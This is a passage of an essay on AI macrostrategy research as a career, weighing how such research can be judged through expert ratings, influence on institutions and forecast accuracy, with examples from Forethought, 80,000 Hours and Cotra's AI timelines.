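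The remaining option is to found an organisation. Forethought's list *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* includes an independent group that would test whether AI models behave as their developers promise. Forethought also planned to pilot a programme in late 2026 to recruit and support founders, and MATS has added a track for them. But 80,000 Hours suggests founding only to people who already have a project in mind and have spent time working in this field or a related one. Most people looking for their first job in macrostrategy don't meet both conditions.

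## Can anyone tell whether strategy research is good?

Employers struggle to pick out good applicants partly because the work is hard to judge. Much of it concerns AI systems that nobody has built and political situations that haven't arisen, with little historical precedent. 80,000 Hours accepts that this makes it hard to check whether a conclusion matches reality. Strategists lack the experiments that sooner or later expose a false theory in chemistry, so a mistake can last as long as it stays persuasive, and may attract funding, an audience and junior colleagues who build on it.

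Even the arrival of advanced AI won't settle every dispute about whether strategy research was good. Suppose researchers warn that a small group could use AI to seize power, companies add safeguards, and nobody attempts a coup. We couldn't tell whether the warning worked or there was never much danger, because we can't rerun history without the safeguards.

People inside the field have doubts too. Taylor, the new Forethought fellow who missed the quicker correction of empirical research, wrote that the job sometimes felt like "writing in Google Docs with unclear prospects of getting anywhere", though the leadership knew about the problem and was trying to address it. Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, reported that some colleagues thought most work on AI futures is "low quality and won't matter at all", and that it is easy to spend one's time on interesting but pointless things.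 They wanted Forethought to concentrate harder on impact. Hadshar agreed that the dangers were real but feared that this approach could kill curiosity.

The harsher remark was an opinion about the field in general, not a measurement. But Taylor and Hadshar were both writing under a post meant to attract applicants, where they had good reason to sound positive.

Without a direct test, people have to judge the research by what experts think of it, whether anyone acts on it, and how accurate its predictions are.

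### What experts think

Flynn held that good disentanglement research, which makes vague questions answerable, is "pretty easy to identify" once it is finished. He compared it to a great novel, which readers can appreciate even if they couldn't write one. But a strategy paper also has to be right, and an original, well-organised argument can rest on a false premise. Flynn's claim is more plausible about whether a paper clarifies a question than about whether its answer is right. A reader can often see that a confused question has become clearer, and can later see whether other researchers found the new questions useful.

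*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Nuño Sempere, 2022) gives some reason to doubt expert ratings. In this experiment, six effective altruism researchers whom Sempere held in high regard each spent one to two hours rating 15 very different research documents. They compared the value of the documents in pairs, using an app that combined their answers. They were estimating counterfactual value, meaning how much difference it made that each document existed.

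Their ratings varied greatly. Individual researchers also gave inconsistent answers when the app posed similar comparisons in different ways. For example, someone might rate A ten times as valuable as B, and B ten times as valuable as C. That makes A worth 100 times as much as C, but the same person might say 20 when asked to compare A and C directly. Sempere concluded that people in the movement might have relatively undeveloped views about what different projects are worth.

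The experiment doesn't refute Flynn. Six people is a small sample, and they spent only four to eight minutes per document (one to two hours for 15), so the ratings must largely reflect opinions the researchers already held. Counterfactual value also depends on who read a document and what they did next, so two experts could agree that a paper is excellent but disagree about how much it mattered. Still, anyone deciding whether to fund this research or spend a career on it needs to know how much it matters.

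Better methods could help a little. Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, points out that it is more concrete to ask how much better one work is than another than to ask what a work is worth. With enough comparisons, random errors tend to cancel out, though errors that all the raters share do not.

Shared errors are a serious risk in a field this small. A commenter under Flynn's post argued that when many different perspectives, developed separately, all favour the same action, that is good evidence for it. Agreement among people who learned from one another is much weaker evidence. Hadshar described Forethought's six researchers in 2025 as having "fairly correlated views", and Taylor worried that the group was "a bit of an echo chamber". Lizka Vaintrob thought most of Forethought's work relied on conceptual models borrowed in part from a narrow group of writers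 on AI, including Joe Carlsmith, formerly of Open Philanthropy. People who borrow a model may not notice that they don't accept its background assumptions.

Max Dalton, who leads Forethought, agreed that most of the team held views somewhat similar to Carlsmith's, but thought they had mostly not reached them by deferring. He also wanted to hire people who would explore other perspectives. If he is right about deference, the team's agreement is stronger evidence for those views, because several people have checked the reasoning for themselves. But the researchers also chose to join an organisation founded on the idea that AI will transform the world, and Forethought chose them, so that could explain their similar views even if nobody deferred.

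The team does disagree about a lot, including the risk that AI takes over, whether to pause AI development, and whether AI systems should have rights. But one colleague thought it would be frustrating and unproductive to hire people with fundamentally different assumptions, such as those who regard AI as a "normal technology", though having them visit for a week might be great. Hiring this way is reasonable for a small team, but it means the most basic criticisms will usually have to come from outside.

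The same overlap affects endorsements. In *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, its fundraising page, Forethought quotes Carlsmith, who calls its niche "highly neglected and crucially important". Carlsmith is well qualified to judge, but praise from someone who already shares most of the team's views can't show that those views are right, and a sceptic's praise would be better evidence.

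Some of the missing expertise is practical. Another commenter on Flynn's post, who knew the medical establishment from experience, thought that if ten smart effective altruists tried to list every possible hypothesis about how it works, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities that are at least as complicated, so the commenter recommended spending time inside such institutions.

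This objection also suggests a way to check some of the research. If a paper assumes that a ministry could inspect data centres within six months, somebody who has run government inspections can say whether that is realistic. But nobody has comparable experience to draw on when judging claims about how a society of digital minds should govern itself.

### Whether anyone acts on it

80,000 Hours says macrostrategy has a track record of influence. Its first example is AI welfare, the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pioneered it while looking for enormous, neglected issues, and it is now on the agenda at the AI company Anthropic. 80,000 Hours also credits the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord with first emphasising the interests of all future generations when comparing global problems, and traces the field of wild animal welfare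 to researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng.

The AI welfare example is good evidence that an abstract idea can reach a company that might act on it, though nobody yet knows whether any AI system has welfare. The claim about future generations gives MacAskill and Ord too much credit. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also prevent all future generations. MacAskill and Ord did more than Parfit to turn that idea into advice about careers and donations.

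Ord also provides the main example from government. After he wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, the UN Secretary-General's office invited him to advise it. He contributed to a major UN report that called for AI regulation, new international institutions to govern existential risks, and a lab to monitor long-term issues. 80,000 Hours describes these proposals as in keeping with many of Ord's ideas, but that doesn't establish how many of them the UN would have made without him. The proposals also may not lead to institutions that work.

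The larger problem is that the examples are chosen because they are successes. For more, 80,000 Hours refers readers to those FHI highlighted in its own retrospective. Suppose an institute publishes 200 ideas over 20 years and governments or companies take up four. It can list the same four successes whether the other 196 were useful, pointless or wrong. Researchers could test this more fairly by starting with everything FHI published in one year, say 2014, and asking people outside the field what became of each item.

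Forethought's claims raise the same difficulty. On its *Donate* page, Forethought says its research has fed into AI companies' plans, helped bring about a safety-focused venture capital fund, and shaped 80,000 Hours' list of top problems. Charities naturally mention only their successes when asking for money. 80,000 Hours also names Forethought as the clearest example of the field it recommends. The two organisations already think alike, so Forethought's influence on 80,000 Hours is weaker evidence than influence on someone who started out unconvinced.

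Influential research can also do harm. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which warned vividly of imminent global famine. Several governments then acted on the fear of overpopulation. President Nixon signed a law setting up a commission on population growth. Many Indian states required sterilisation for access to water, electricity, ration cards, medical care or pay raises, and China introduced its one-child policy. 80,000 Hours calls the fears wildly overblown and the measures unnecessary and often very harmful. How much of this was due to one book is debatable, but the book would rate very highly if research were judged by influence alone.

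Strategy researchers could make a similar mistake. Flynn reported in 2017 that thoughtful people had given him at least minimally plausible arguments that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cyber security might be good. They were exploring these ideas and didn't firmly hold them. A government that adopted one because of a clever paper could do a lot of damage before anyone discovered the flaw.

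A better argument from 80,000 Hours than its list of successes is that macrostrategy research has helped widen the range of AI risks people work on. The field originally focused on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Now some people also try to stop others from using AI to engineer pandemics, and some measure how far AI is taking influence away from humans. No one knows which risks will turn out to be serious, so covering more of them is useful even if researchers have ranked them wrongly. This supports spending some effort on finding neglected problems. It gives less support to any particular paper, because every new concern draws on the same few people, and some will turn out to be mistakes.

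### Whether its predictions come true

Ehrlich's book opened by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, so readers could see within about a decade that it was wrong. Strategy researchers sometimes make predictions that are nearly as clear. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI.

In her 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra gave a median date of 2055 for transformative AI and a chance of up to 15% that it would arrive by 2036. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), she gave her earlier median as about 2050, moved it to about 2040, and raised the chance by 2036 to 35%. She changed her estimates partly because she was now using a more specific and somewhat lower bar for what counts as transformative.

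Progress since then has supported the revision. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its new model had reached 41.3%. That month, the evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

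Cotra's original forecast now looks too slow, but it hasn't been proven wrong. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and informed people still disagree about when it might. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert expected AI to outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050. The institute polled the experts in April and May, before many of the year's most striking results.

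Even a clear outcome in 2036 would be weak evidence of Cotra's skill. If transformative AI arrives by then, the result will favour her 35% forecast over the earlier 15% one by 35 to 15, or about 2.3 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the 15% forecast by 85 to 65, or about 1.3 to 1. To tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, we would need many predictions, most of them about things that happen sooner.

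People can partly check Cotra's method before transformative AI arrives by comparing her separate estimates for hardware prices, spending and algorithms with what happened. Other researchers could also make predictions that can be checked early, such as how much AI will speed up research at a particular company next year, or whether a legislature will pass a certain bill. Someone who is repeatedly wrong about such things deserves less trust on the larger questions.

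Forecasting can't test everything, however. Another commenter on Flynn's post noted that Philip Tetlock's *Superforecasting* distinguishes between generating questions and answering them. Accuracy scores measure how well people answer questions, but much of the value of strategy research lies in finding a question nobody had asked. Forecasts also can't show what would have happened under a policy nobody tried, or settle what a good future would be. Two researchers could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether avoiding suffering matters more than creating happy lives.

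### Whether the questions can wait

The case for leaving the questions until later looks stronger if nobody can judge the answers well today. 80,000 Hours concedes that most of these questions probably aren't the most urgent ones humanity faces. It still wants some people to work on them now, partly because AI abilities develop too unevenly for anyone to count on automating the research soon.

Mathematics shows how uneven progress can be. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody had to trust Claude's judgement or read the whole proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct.

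No tool can check strategic conclusions the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. A computer could confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the dispute is usually about the premises, such as how a government would react to a rival's breakthrough. An AI system could write a thousand plausible papers on that question in an afternoon, and readers would still have to decide which to believe. As AI improves, strategy research will become easier to produce sooner than it becomes easier to judge. AI could help with judging it by making forecasts that people can score, or by finding contradictions in an argument.

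People also have to make some decisions before more capable AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people can't always delegate the challenges of rapid AI progress to future AI systems. Forethought's researchers disagree about how much can be left for later. That should depend on when a decision is due and whether it can be reversed. Safeguards against an AI-assisted coup need to be in place before AI can assist one, so researchers can't leave that problem to systems that capable. The question of which moral theory is right can probably wait, as long as nobody makes an irreversible choice that depends on the answer.
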